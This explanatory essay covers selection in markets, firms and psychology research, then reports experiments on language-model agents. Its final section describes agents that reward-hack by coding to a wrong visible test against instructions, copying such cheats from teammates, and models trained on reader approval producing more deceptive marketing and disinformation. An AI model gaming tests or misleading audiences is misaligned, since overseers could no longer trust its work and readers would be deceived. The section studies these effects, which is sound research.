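Traders who learn can survive, but slow learners lose wealth to faster ones. A trader who has to estimate one more unknown quantity than a rival also learns the truth eventually, but loses money in the meantime. The formula that Blume and Easley use implies that this trader's wealth relative to the rival's falls about tenfold each time the number of rounds grows a hundredfold.

The arithmetic closely matches that of biological selection. Norman showed that, with logarithmic preferences and some restrictions on how conditions change, traders' shares of consumption follow the replicator dynamics, a standard equation in evolutionary game theory. In *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, Blume and Easley (2008) nevertheless call their work economic, not biological, because they see no market counterpart to genes. Money that a trader wins stays with that trader, and the simplest models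 assume that the trader's beliefs stay the same too, so they meet Winter's requirement that a successful rule persist only by assumption.

### When nobody can bet against a mistake

An accurate trader gains from other people's errors only by taking the other side of their bets. In an incomplete market, the asset needed for such a bet may not exist. Blume and Easley construct a case with a single asset that doubles a buyer's money each period. One trader knows this, and another believes it triples. They are equally patient and start with equal wealth. Because there is only one asset, they earn the same return.

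With the preferences in the example, a person who expects a higher return saves more, so the optimist saves 50% more than the accurate trader. The optimist's wealth relative to the accurate trader's therefore grows by a factor of 1.5 every period, and after eleven periods the accurate trader has about 1% of the total. The accurate trader has made no mistake and is content to spend more now, given what the asset really pays. If there were a claim that paid out only if the asset tripled, the accurate trader could sell it to the optimist and profit from the optimist's error.

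The result depends on people's preferences as well as on the missing claim. Some people would save less if they expected a higher return, since they would need to save less to reach the same future wealth, and optimists with these preferences would fall behind.

### Noise traders

In finance, "noise traders" are people who trade on signals that carry no information. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1991) argued in *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* that noise traders could come to own most of the wealth. In their model, noise traders misjudge how much returns vary, take too much risk and earn higher average returns than investors who have correct beliefs and the same aversion to risk.

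A higher average return does not guarantee survival. In a variation on a coin example from Blume and Easley, each trader has a separate coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and every dollar bet on the correct side pays $2. An accurate trader bets 60% of their money on heads and the rest on tails, while an overconfident trader bets 80% on heads and the rest on tails. The overconfident trader's expected return is 12% a round, compared with 4% for the accurate trader. After 100 rounds with the expected 60 heads, the accurate trader has about 7.5 times their starting wealth, and the overconfident trader has lost more than 99.9% of theirs.

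De Long and colleagues anticipated this objection and argued that a few lucky noise traders could sustain the wealth of the whole group. In the coin example, an overconfident trader's expected wealth after 100 rounds is more than 80,000 times the starting amount. But most of that average comes from traders who throw about 86 heads in 100, which fewer than one in ten million would do. Blume and Easley prove that in a model of this kind, any fixed number of noise traders eventually has almost no wealth compared with the same number of accurate traders. The lucky few can sustain the group's wealth only if the number of traders is infinite.

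That answers the argument about luck for a fixed population of traders, but real markets keep attracting newcomers. A steady supply of overconfident ones could hold a share of the wealth even if each eventually lost. De Long and colleagues also assumed that noise traders do not affect prices. Traders who owned most of the market surely would, and that might give better-informed investors a chance to profit.

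*The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2006) allows for this effect on prices. Its traders spend nothing until a distant final date, so patience plays no part. Pessimists still die out, and so do extreme optimists, but moderate optimists can displace investors with correct beliefs. Cautious investors hold less stock than would make their wealth grow fastest, and mild optimism offsets that caution. For example, if relative risk aversion is 2 (someone at 1 maximises long-run growth) and stock dividends vary by 15% a year, the paper's formula implies that investors who overestimate annual growth by less than 4.5 percentage points displace those with correct beliefs. The accurate investors who die out chose safety over growth, so their disappearance does not mean they were foolish.

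Kogan and colleagues also found that traders can affect prices after they have lost nearly all their money. A 2004 draft of their paper describes a trader who spends a small amount on claims that pay out when the economy does badly. Other people badly need money then, so even a small purchase raises the price of these claims a great deal and makes ordinary shares less attractive by comparison. Their formulas imply that a trader with 0.3% of all wealth halves the price of the stock relative to a safe bond. This is an extreme case, but it means that we cannot tell from traders' wealth alone whether a mistaken belief has stopped affecting prices.

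In *Market Selection* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2009), the same team let traders spend along the way and looked for general conditions under which the hypothesis holds in complete markets. When traders differ only in their beliefs, it holds if the economy's total resources are bounded, or if there is a limit to how averse traders become to a given percentage loss as their consumption changes. If neither condition is met, traders with worse forecasts may survive.

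Even where mistaken investors are certain to lose out eventually, it may take centuries. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) fitted a model to realistic figures and found selection "excessively slow". In Kogan and colleagues' model, if annual growth has a standard deviation of 15%, an investor with logarithmic preferences who overestimates growth by one percentage point would take about 2,100 years to fall to 1% of an accurate investor's wealth. With an error of five points, it would take about 83 years.

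### How much real firms differ

Productivity varies widely among producers in the same industry. *Dispersion in Dispersion* reports Chad Syverson's finding that, in narrowly defined American manufacturing industries in 1977, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity produced about four times as much per unit of labour as one at the 10th percentile. If competition quickly removed weak producers, those that remained should be about equally productive.

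Not all of that productivity gap is waste. Smith, Blackwood and colleagues note in *National Chains and Trends in Retail Productivity Dispersion* that it may reflect differences in technology and market structure, as well as obstacles that stop business from moving to better firms. A plant with expensive machines produces more per worker, but it also has to pay for the machines.

Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, in *What Drives Differences in Management?*, surveyed 32,000 American manufacturing plants and found large differences in management practices. These differences accounted for about a fifth of the spread in productivity, roughly as much as research and development and twice as much as information technology. About 40% of the variation in management was between plants owned by the same firm. Bankruptcy is a poor way to remove variation within firms, because it affects a firm's good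 plants along with its bad ones.

Competition seems to favour better management. *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (Bloom and Van Reenen, 2007) reports that, among 732 medium-sized firms in the United States, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, better-managed firms were more productive, more profitable and more likely to survive. Some of this correlation may arise because profitable firms can afford better managers.

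Price's equation can split an industry's productivity growth into selection and change within firms. Suppose two firms start with half the business each and productivities of 100 and 200, so the average is 150. The better firm's share then rises to 60%, and each firm's productivity rises by 5. The average rises to 165, with ten points coming from selection, as business moves to the better firm, and five from improvement within the firms. If the weaker firm had closed, its whole effect on the average would have counted as selection.

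In *Management as a Technology?*, Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2015) similarly divided up the differences in management between countries, using data on more than 10,000 firms in 30 countries. The United States had the best management once they gave larger firms more weight. About a fifth of the differences between countries arose because better-managed firms won more of the market in some countries than in others. The rest had other sources, such as better management in the typical firm, though selection may have contributed there too by closing the worst firms before anyone surveyed them. A comparison between countries also does not show how much of any one country's growth came from selection.

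A wide spread is also poor evidence of how fast weak firms leave. Suppose 10% of weak firms and 5% of strong ones close each year, and half of all new firms are weak. If the total number of firms stays constant, weak firms settle at a third of the industry, even though they close at twice the rate of strong ones. An industry in which weak firms rarely close could have the same mix if most new firms were strong. To distinguish the two cases, researchers have to follow individual firms from opening to closure.

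In *Management and Firm Dynamism*, Bloom, Hartley and colleagues (2025) followed plants as they opened, closed and changed owners. They found that better-managed firms buy, sell, open and close more plants than other firms do. The plants these firms open are also better managed, and the plants they buy perform better afterwards. This is good evidence for heredity among firms, which Penrose and Winter had thought was missing or unreliable. Takeovers also make selection harder to separate from change inside a firm, because a takeover both increases the successful firm's share of plants and changes how the acquired plant works.

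In the May 2025 version of the paper, the researchers use a model to estimate that banning mergers and acquisitions would lower GDP by about 15%. They also report that stronger competition raises productivity by moving business away from badly managed plants. The 15% depends on the model's assumptions, since no country has tried such a ban, but it suggests that selection among firms works through purchases as well as bankruptcy. Buyers deliberately choose which firms to acquire, so this part of the process is closer to breeding than to Alchian's example of travellers running out of fuel.

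### Where market selection is strong

How often people repeat a decision may matter as much as how wrong they are. The trader who believes the probability is 60% and bets every trading day falls to 1% of the accurate trader's wealth in less than a year. A firm that made an equally costly mistake once every five years, when choosing a factory site, would take more than a thousand years to fall as far behind.

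People may learn from each other long before a market removes those who are mistaken. Blume and Easley contrast well-developed financial markets, where people trade faster than they learn, with the housing market in Ithaca, New York, where houses sell so rarely that ideas may spread faster than money changes hands. They expect shifts in wealth to drive the financial markets and imitation to drive the housing market. Imitation can still be a form of selection, but it favors whatever people notice and copy, which may not be what makes a profit.

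Selection for profit is therefore strongest when firms or traders often repeat the same costly choice, keep their methods, and have rivals who can expand at their expense. It weakens when a firm is the only supplier of something essential, when its backers keep covering its losses, or when nobody can bet against a popular error. Stronger selection would drive out the firm that pays commission and ignores complaints if buyers can compare sellers' records before they buy, but otherwise misleading buyers may be the most profitable method, and stronger selection would spread it faster.

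## A case in science: weak methods that spread and the attempt to reverse them

Scientists compete for jobs and grants partly by publishing, and the methods that yield the most papers are not always the ones that find the truth. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, argue that selection can therefore fill a field with weak methods even if every scientist is honest. Psychology is a good place to test this argument and to see whether people can undo such a result, since psychologists have been trying to for more than a decade.

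### Sixty years of small studies

A study's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real effect. In 1962 the psychologist Jacob Cohen warned that most studies in his field had far too little power, and other critics kept repeating the warning. To see whether power had improved, Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of it in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011. The average power to detect a small effect was 24%, so a typical study would miss such an effect about three times out of four. Power showed no sign of improving, as time explained only about 0.1% of the variation between reviews.

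Researchers can publish more papers by running many small studies instead of a few large ones. Suppose a psychologist can recruit 1,280 participants, one in five of the hypotheses worth testing is true, and journals accept only positive results. If the true effects are of medium size, ten studies of 128 participants have 80% power and yield on average 1.6 true findings and 0.4 false ones. Forty studies of 32 participants have only 28% power, but they yield 2.2 true findings and 1.6 false ones. With the smaller studies, the psychologist publishes nearly twice as many papers, and the share that are wrong rises from 20% to 42%.

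Psychologists might realize that small studies lead to more publications and choose to run them for that reason. Or some might run small studies because their supervisors did, publish more than their colleagues, and go on to train more students. Smaldino and McElreath modeled the second process.

### Labs that never cheat

The model contains 100 labs. Each has a level of effort *e* between 1 and 100, which stands for all the care it takes to avoid false positives. Careful work is slow, so in each period a lab starts a new study with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ *e*. One new hypothesis in ten is true. A lab with power *W* confirms a true hypothesis with probability *W* and wrongly confirms a false one with probability

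*W* / (1 + (1 − *W*)*e*)

Journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones. Each paper adds one point to the lab's score.

At the end of each period, the model picks ten labs at random and closes the oldest. It then picks ten at random again, and the highest-scoring one produces a new lab, much as a successful professor's student might start one. The new lab inherits its parent's methods almost exactly. Only one new lab in a hundred differs in effort, usually by about one point.

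Labs in the model never cheat or change their methods after they open, so selection is the only one of the three routes from an incentive to behaviour that operates. Yet when Smaldino and McElreath held power at 80% and let effort vary between generations, effort fell to the bottom of the scale, a result the model's formulas explain.

| Effort | Studies per 100 periods | False-positive rate | Papers per 100 periods | Share of papers that are false |
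|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 (the starting level) | 63 | 5% | 8 | 36% |
| 15 | 76 | 20% | 20 | 69% |
| 1 | 100 | 67% | 68 | 88% |

The careless lab's advantage comes mostly from its false positives and much less from its speed. In 100 periods it makes eight true discoveries, compared with the careful lab's five, because power in this model does not depend on effort. It also produces 60 false discoveries in that time.

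When Smaldino and McElreath instead fixed effort and let power vary, the labs ended up confirming every hypothesis they tested. They call that case unrealistic because no real lab could get away with it. But it illustrates why they treat power as something an institution might keep high by checking it, while referees have difficulty spotting false positives.

The simulations give little indication of how fast real methods would decline. A simulated lab lasts about 100 periods on average, and each simulation ran for a million periods, or roughly 10,000 lab lifetimes, which would be 300,000 years if a real lab lasts thirty. The decline would be much faster if students differed more from their supervisors or if established labs copied successful rivals, but nobody has measured either well enough to estimate the speed. The direction of the change is more certain. Smaldino and McElreath expect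 it to hold if negative results are harder to publish or if lower effort lets a lab produce more, though they did not test the full range of assumptions. They also accept that real careers depend on more than the number of papers, which is one reason so much good science survives.

### Why punishing failed replications did not help

Replication means repeating a study to see whether the result holds up. In Smaldino and McElreath's model, it did not keep effort from collapsing, even under generous conditions. Journals published every replication, and each was worth half as much as a new finding. A lab gained a tenth of a point if another lab confirmed its result and lost 100 points if another lab failed to. Requiring labs to devote a quarter or even half of their studies to replication slowed the decline but did not stop it.

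Part of the reason is that the top-scoring lab in each draw founds the new lab, and a careless lab that escapes detection scores highest. Suppose that five of the ten labs in a draw are careful and score 8 each. The other five are careless, and each has an even chance of scoring 20 or losing 100 points. The careless labs do far worse on average, but at least one of them escapes detection in 97% of draws, so a careless lab founds the new one. Smaldino and McElreath found the same pattern in a simpler version of the model without evolution. With enough replication, careful labs had the higher average, but the top scorers were still careless.

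The punishment also weakens as standards fall, because the labs doing the checking get worse too. The model's formulas imply that about 47% of replications contradict the original paper if all labs work at the starting level of effort. At the lowest level, only about 32% do, even though far more of the papers are false, because a careless replication confirms a false claim two times out of three. Careful labs are sometimes punished too, since a replication with 80% power fails to confirm one true finding in five.

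Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the model from its written description without first looking at the original code. Smaldino and McElreath joined later, to discuss the results. The rebuilt model reproduced four of the five figures of simulation results, but not the one in which labs could evolve to do more or fewer replications.

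In the original, replications rose slowly from 1% of studies to about 8% because of a coding error. The program always used a lab's starting replication rate instead of its current one, so the current rate had no effect on success and only drifted. With the error corrected, replication rose to nearly 100% of studies after about 730,000 periods and then declined, while effort fell to the same low level as before.

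The scoring explains the surge in replications. At first only 12.5% of a lab's new studies give a positive result, so a new study earns an eighth of a point on average, while a replication always earns half a point. Leaving aside the later bonuses and penalties, new studies become the better choice only when more than half of them come out positive, which happens once effort drops below about 3.6. Until then selection favours replications, especially quick, careless ones, because they earn as many points as good ones. The original conclusion stands, and the correction gives more reason to doubt that rewarding replication can fix a field, since the labs' methods kept deteriorating even during a long stretch when they did almost nothing but replicate.

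Kohrt and colleagues doubt that an ordinary code review would have caught the error. They also mention a version of the model in which labs reproduce in proportion to their scores. It gave much the same result, so the decline does not depend entirely on the rule that the top scorer wins.

### When careful work also pays

Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, kept most of this model but questioned one assumption. Smaldino and McElreath's labs draw hypotheses as if from a bag, and one in ten is true however hard the lab works. Real scientists can read the literature, build theories and discard bad ideas before testing them. In Stewart and Plotkin's version, the chance that a lab's hypothesis is true is

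(*b*₀ + *b*₁(*e* − 1)) / *e*

A lab with the minimum effort of 1 tests ideas that are true with probability *b*₀, and the chance approaches *b*₁ as effort increases.

They simulated three cases. In two, the share of true hypotheses was fixed, at 1% or 25%, and effort collapsed in both. In the third, labs could raise the share from 1% towards 25% by working harder. Effort then rose and false positives became rare, even without replication. A larger share of true hypotheses was therefore not enough to sustain effort unless labs had to work for it.

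The table applies Stewart and Plotkin's formulas to the second and third cases. It assumes that labs never miss a true effect and that even the most careful ones wrongly confirm 4% of false hypotheses.

| Effort | Papers per 100 periods if 25% of hypotheses are always true | Papers per 100 periods if effort improves them from 1% towards 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 29 | 18.6 |
| 3 | 27 | 19.9 |
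| 7 | 24 | 21.0 |
| 20 | 21 | 20.0 |

In the middle column, less effort always means more papers. In the last column, a lab at 7 loses papers if it becomes slightly less careful, because more of its ideas are wrong and it is still careful enough to notice the errors. Selection therefore keeps labs near 7.

The same column shows how limited this protection is. A lab that dropped straight to minimum effort would publish nearly five times as much as its careful rivals by declaring every hypothesis true. Stewart and Plotkin's good outcome survives because their analysis considers only labs that differ slightly from the rest, and their simulated labs change effort one unit at a time. They acknowledge that the bad outcome is always stable too, so a field already at minimum effort would not recover through small improvements. The model also leaves out that other scientists would probably notice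 a lab that confirmed everything, which keeps some labs from dropping to minimum effort.

Stewart and Plotkin also changed how effort affects the detection of true effects, but that does not explain the different result, because the labs in their model still deteriorated whenever effort did not lead to better hypotheses. The two models differ on whether careful work ever helps a lab publish. The answer probably varies by field. When theory rules out most ideas in advance, a careful lab can avoid wasting studies on them, but it has no such advantage in a field where almost any idea seems plausible.

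Replication also looks more useful here. It did not help without theory, but in some simulations with theory it determined whether careful work took over. But a high rate of replication could sometimes move a field from the good state to the bad one, so Stewart and Plotkin recommend it as a supplement.

### What happened in psychology

Around 2012, psychologists began to report that many well-known findings did not hold up when others repeated the studies. Reformers asked for larger samples, stricter statistics and preregistration (recording research plans before collecting data). *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?* (Bogdan, 2025) looked for the effects of these reforms in 240,355 psychology papers from 2004 to 2024.

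The measure was the *p* value, the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect. Psychologists usually count a result as significant if this is below 0.05. Bogdan compared strong results, below 0.01, with weak ones, between 0.01 and 0.05. When studies have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power), only about 26% of significant results are weak. With 24% power the figure is about 61%, and with no real effect it is 80%. If the share of significant results that are weak falls, the field has therefore probably become more reliable, unless its researchers have merely moved to topics where effects are bigger.

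Weak results became less common in every branch of psychology, and samples grew. In *How Psychological Study Results Have Changed Since the Replication Crisis Began*, a summary for the Association for Psychological Science, Bogdan reports that the median study in social psychology had about 80 to 100 participants for most of the period from 2004 to 2014 and has about 250 now. In cognitive, developmental and clinical psychology, samples are 50% to 100% larger than a decade ago. *Published correlational effect sizes in social and developmental psychology* also reports growth, with median samples rising from 145 to 300 in social psychology and from 147 to 267 in developmental psychology, although a second dataset in the same study showed more modest growth.

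That is a large change after half a century without one, but small effects are still hard to detect. In a study that compares two groups of equal size, increasing the total number of participants from 90 to 250 raises the power to detect a small effect from about 16% to 35%. For an effect twice that size, power rises from about 47% to 88%.

A bigger sample also doesn't guarantee a better study. *Challenging the N-Heuristic* found that effect size predicted whether a psychological result would replicate but sample size did not, although the 215 psychologists in its survey rated a large sample as the most important sign of replicability. If journals reward sample size for its own sake, researchers could respond by running cheap online questionnaires and dropping questions that need laborious experiments.

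A direct test is to repeat the studies. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers, published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals, in fields from economics to education. Most replications were large enough to detect an effect of the original size almost every time. 49% of the papers replicated by the usual standard, which is a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original. The median effect, measured as a correlation, was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications.

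The failure of half the papers to replicate does not mean that half were false, because a replication can miss a real effect or differ from the original in some way that matters. Tyner and colleagues also tried twelve other measures of success, which gave success rates from 29% to 75%. They had chosen only positive results to replicate, and luck had inflated some of those effects.

Success did not vary significantly with the year of publication. This is only weak evidence against Bogdan, because the project could not have detected a modest improvement. With 164 papers, a comparison of the earlier half with the later half has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The papers also stop in 2018, and many of the reforms came late in the period or after it. The project provides a reasonable baseline for the literature that worried the reformers, but it does not establish what they achieved.

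The replication rate also bears on the dispute between the two models. In a related sample of 200 papers, about 90% of the statistical claims were significant. Researchers who chose their hypotheses very well might achieve that honestly, as Stewart and Plotkin's careful labs partly do, but then most of the findings should have replicated. Only about half did, which suggests that selective publication and flexible methods produced many of the positive results. This is closer to what Smaldino and McElreath describe.

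### Altered rewards and deliberate effort

Warnings alone had failed for fifty years, so something else must have changed after 2012, and the best candidate is what journals required. According to *A Systematic Review on the Evolution of Power Analysis Practices*, several psychology journals have required authors to justify their sample sizes since 2016. The share of papers reporting a power analysis, a calculation of how many participants a study needs, rose from 10% in 2015–2016 to 30% in 2020–2021.

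*The influence of journal submission guidelines on authors' reporting of statistics* followed two leading journals up to 2020. In both, authors increasingly reported effect sizes and confidence intervals, which show how uncertain an estimate is. The increase was larger in *Psychological Science*, whose guidelines asked for them. This suggests that the guidelines helped, but also that something else contributed, since the other journal improved too. But authors met the new requirement more readily than they changed how they reasoned. They rarely discussed the intervals they had added, and replications remained a tiny fraction of the papers.

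Other rewards shifted too. Papers with strong results had always attracted more citations, and Bogdan found that this advantage grew. The most competitive journals used to publish weaker results than other journals, but now they publish stronger ones.

The reformers deliberately brought about many of these changes in rewards. Editors and referees are researchers, and like the fishers Ostrom studied, they changed the rules they competed under. Smaldino and McElreath had predicted this, since they expected little from individual virtue and more from institutions. Online recruitment may also have helped by making it cheaper and easier to survey hundreds of people. According to APS's account, memory research, which often cannot recruit online, tends to have weaker results than questionnaire research on personality. Nobody has worked out how much each cause contributed.

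The reversal is incomplete in academic careers. *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?* reports that researchers at the highest-ranked universities tend to publish the weakest *p* values. Bogdan attributes about two thirds of this pattern to a preference at those universities for laborious and subtle topics, which would be a legitimate reason. The rest might mean that the most desirable jobs are still awarded for something other than sound results. If so, and if selection works as Smaldino and McElreath propose, the researchers training the next generation are not the ones whose methods reformers would choose.

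### Was it selection at all?

Smaldino and McElreath show that selection could have kept statistical power low, but their evidence that it did is weaker. They concede that the historical record is not enough to show which process was responsible, and they suspect a mixture.

Scientists' choices alone could have made weak methods common. In *Current Incentives for Scientists Lead to Underpowered Studies with Erroneous Conclusions*, Higginson and Munafò (2016) calculated how a scientist with limited resources could get the most career value from publications. Labs in their model do not copy each other or go out of business. The best strategy is to spend most of one's effort on new findings and run small studies with 10% to 40% statistical power, and about half of the resulting papers reach wrong conclusions. Higginson and Munafò also predicted that power would rise if journals insisted on larger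 samples, which is roughly what happened.

The sixty-year record fits their account slightly better. In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, labs get steadily worse until they can get no worse, whereas the statistical power of real studies was low in 1960 and stayed low. Steady incentives acting on people's choices would keep power flat. Selection would do so only if the decline had ended before the record began, or if something was limiting selection.

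The recent improvement also seems too fast to have come from selection through the training of students. If 4% of a field's researchers leave each year and newcomers replace them, only a third of the field is new after ten years. Even if every newcomer ran large studies, the median sample in social psychology would probably have stayed well below 250 if the other two thirds had kept their old methods. Many established researchers must therefore have changed their methods. Some may have copied successful colleagues, which is still selection, but a journal's rule affects everyone who submits, including those with no successful colleague to copy.

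The pressure to publish is easier to document. Evolutionary biologists hired by the French research agency CNRS in 2013 had 22 papers on average, up from 12.5 among those hired in 2005. But longer publication lists don't necessarily mean hastier work. *More Papers, Not More Output* (2026) argues that the growth of research teams changes how to read the model's assumptions about output and quality. If five researchers who each write one paper a year start adding their names to each other's papers, each will be credited with five a year, but the total will still be five. Even a real increase in pressure would show only that the criterion of success favours quantity. *Understanding of researcher behavior is required to improve data reliability* notes that it is still unclear how far the strategies in such models affect what researchers do.

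Showing selection on methods would require records of individual researchers, like the staff records in the sales firm. They would need to show that students keep their supervisors' sample sizes and statistical habits, that those with weaker habits more often get jobs and students of their own, and that these differences account for more of the change in the field than researchers changing their minds. Price's equation would then divide the total change between selection and changes of mind. Without such records, psychology is good evidence that rewards can keep well-meaning people using poor methods for decades, and that the same people can improve those methods within about ten years once they change what journals accept. It is much weaker evidence that poor methods spread because the researchers who used them got more jobs and trained more students than others did.

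## Whether software agents drift into harm without aiming at it

Experiments on software agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, can separate the effects of selection from those of choice because the experimenter controls what information each agent receives. The records in psychology cannot do this. If a population of agents gets worse at its work even though no agent ever receives information about which behavior is rewarded, neither strategy nor reinforcement can be the cause.

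### A market for arithmetic

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up such a population in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Their twenty agents all ran on Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

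Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One market charged agents 500 units for a wrong answer and nothing for length. The other charged nothing for errors but one unit for each token, or short piece of text, that an agent wrote. Agents whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left. To replace each one, the experimenters picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the language model rewrite that survivor's prompt "with variation". Both markets therefore had variation, differential success and heredity.

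Nobody told the agents the payment rule, their balance or whether an answer was right, and they had no memory of earlier rounds. The model that rewrote the prompts didn't have this information either. In a neutral control, nothing cost or earned money, and each round two randomly chosen agents left and rewritten copies of randomly chosen prompts replaced them. The table gives averages over ten runs of each condition.

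| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors cost money | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral control | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The prompts changed depending on what cost money. Late prompts told the agent to work step by step and check its calculations when errors cost money, and included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory" when tokens did.

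The direction follows from the payment rules. An agent that pays for errors loses 215 units a round on average at 37% accuracy, going bankrupt in about five rounds, but gains 70 a round at 94%. An agent that pays for tokens loses 209 units a round if it writes 309 of them. Even in the last round, the average agent in that market wrote 160 tokens and lost 60 units, so selection was probably still favouring shorter answers when the experiment stopped.

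Selection was also severe in the runs that charged for tokens. In eight of those ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single one of the twenty founders, which never happened in the control.

### Accuracy as a correlated trait

Neither market rewarded agents for being wrong. Accuracy collapsed in the second market because language models get long multiplications right more often when they write out the steps, which uses tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, those that used more tokens tended to be more accurate. The correlation was 0.82, so differences in token use statistically account for about two thirds of the variation in accuracy (0.82² ≈ 0.67). Accuracy was a correlated trait that changed along with token use, as brain size does in mice that breeders select only for weight.

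The correlation was nearly as strong in the neutral control, at 0.78, so selection did not create it. Anyone who had measured it beforehand could have predicted the collapse. As a rule of thumb, agents that are one standard deviation below average in token use will be about 0.82 standard deviations below average in accuracy. Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic because researchers already knew of this link. Other links are harder to foresee. For example, earlier researchers found that training a model to write insecure code made it behave badly in unrelated conversations.

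The collapse also happened only because nobody checked the answers. Agents at the end of the first market wrote 283 more tokens per problem than those at the end of the second, and made 84 fewer errors per hundred problems. If each token cost one unit, the careful agents would do better once an error cost more than about 337 units. A customer who checked the sums and refused to pay for wrong ones might impose such a cost. But many buyers of AI services want short, cheap answers, and in some kinds of work they can't easily check them.

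The agents had no aims that could explain the result, but the experimenters chose what to charge for, just as someone at the sales firm chose what to pay for. The experiment does not show that harmful traits would still spread if people checked for them and could change the payment rule.

### What changed without selection

The rise from 38% to 67% in the neutral control was not statistically significant after correction for the paper's twelve tests (*p* = 0.117). But with only ten runs, a real tendency could easily miss the threshold. A language model asked to vary a short prompt may tend to add detail, including advice to reason carefully. In Price's equation, this tendency would appear in the second term, as copying errors biased in one direction.

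Without the control, an observer would probably have misjudged the effect of selection in both markets. Where errors cost money, accuracy rose by 57 points but ended only 27 points above the control. Where tokens cost money, it fell by 27 points but ended 57 points below the control, because selection had to overcome whatever was pushing accuracy up. Both gaps are statistically significant. The token comparison is cleaner because that market and the control each replaced about two agents a round. The market that charged for errors replaced only 0.74 a round, so its prompts were rewritten less often and probably gained less from rewriting than the control's did.

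Every run that charged for tokens ended with lower accuracy than every run that charged for errors. However, Pilgrim and colleagues used only one model and one kind of task, and they adjusted some settings after a pilot. Their agents also never traded or communicated.

### Training on an audience's approval

El and Zou (2025) tested a different process in *Moloch's Bargain*, whose title alludes to Alexander's essay. They trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions. Another language model played twenty readers, each with a different personal description, who commented on both versions and chose one. El and Zou then trained the writing model on the version most readers chose and discarded the other.

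The table shows results for a variant in which they also trained the model to predict the readers' comments. "Misleading" means misrepresenting the product in the sales task and spreading disinformation in the other two. A third language model, whose accuracy people had checked, made these judgments.

| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained model | Misleading texts before training | Misleading texts after |
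|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading texts became more common in five of the table's six rows, even though the models had explicit instructions to remain truthful. The headline figures sound larger because they are relative. For example, the reported 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media is an increase from 1.7% to 4.8%. The paper's summary also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, but the two numbers in each pair come from different training methods or different models. In the last row, disinformation fell while the model still gained readers, so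 greater persuasiveness did not come with more falsehood in every model.

The gains also appeared with human readers, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%.

Training changed each model by making its successful outputs more likely. This is closer to reinforcement, as with Elster's crying infants, than to survival in a population, since no model went bankrupt or served as a parent to others. El and Zou also had the models write out their reasoning before each message and reinforced the reasoning that led to winning messages, so the design doesn't exclude strategy the way the arithmetic market did. Because the trained models were compared with untrained ones, it is unclear how much of the change came from the readers' preferences. Training another set of models on versions picked at random would be the equivalent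 of a neutral control.

### Cheating that passes between agents

Selection among agents would be faster and harder to contain if they could copy one another without anyone rewriting their prompts or retraining them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether they can in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade special treatment of the test cases and told agents to report any task they could not complete as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer.

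Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, whose agents cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a file of their teammates' earlier programs, each labeled to show whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The agents wrote their own code, so they picked up the method from their teammates rather than copying the text.

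Some agents cheated without an example to follow. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence in their instructions, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty file and instructions without the sentence.

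In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the previous programs of six neighbours, without labels. One agent had orders to cheat in every round. The share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Of the other agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of those with none. When honest agents posted warnings, the final share was 12%.

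This is good evidence that agents copy variants from each other, which is one part of selection, but weaker evidence that success drives the copying. Labeling a cheat "accepted" made agents much more likely to copy it, as selection requires. But when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Agents can learn from a cheat how to pass a test that every honest program fails, so the cheat can spread even where it earns no reward.

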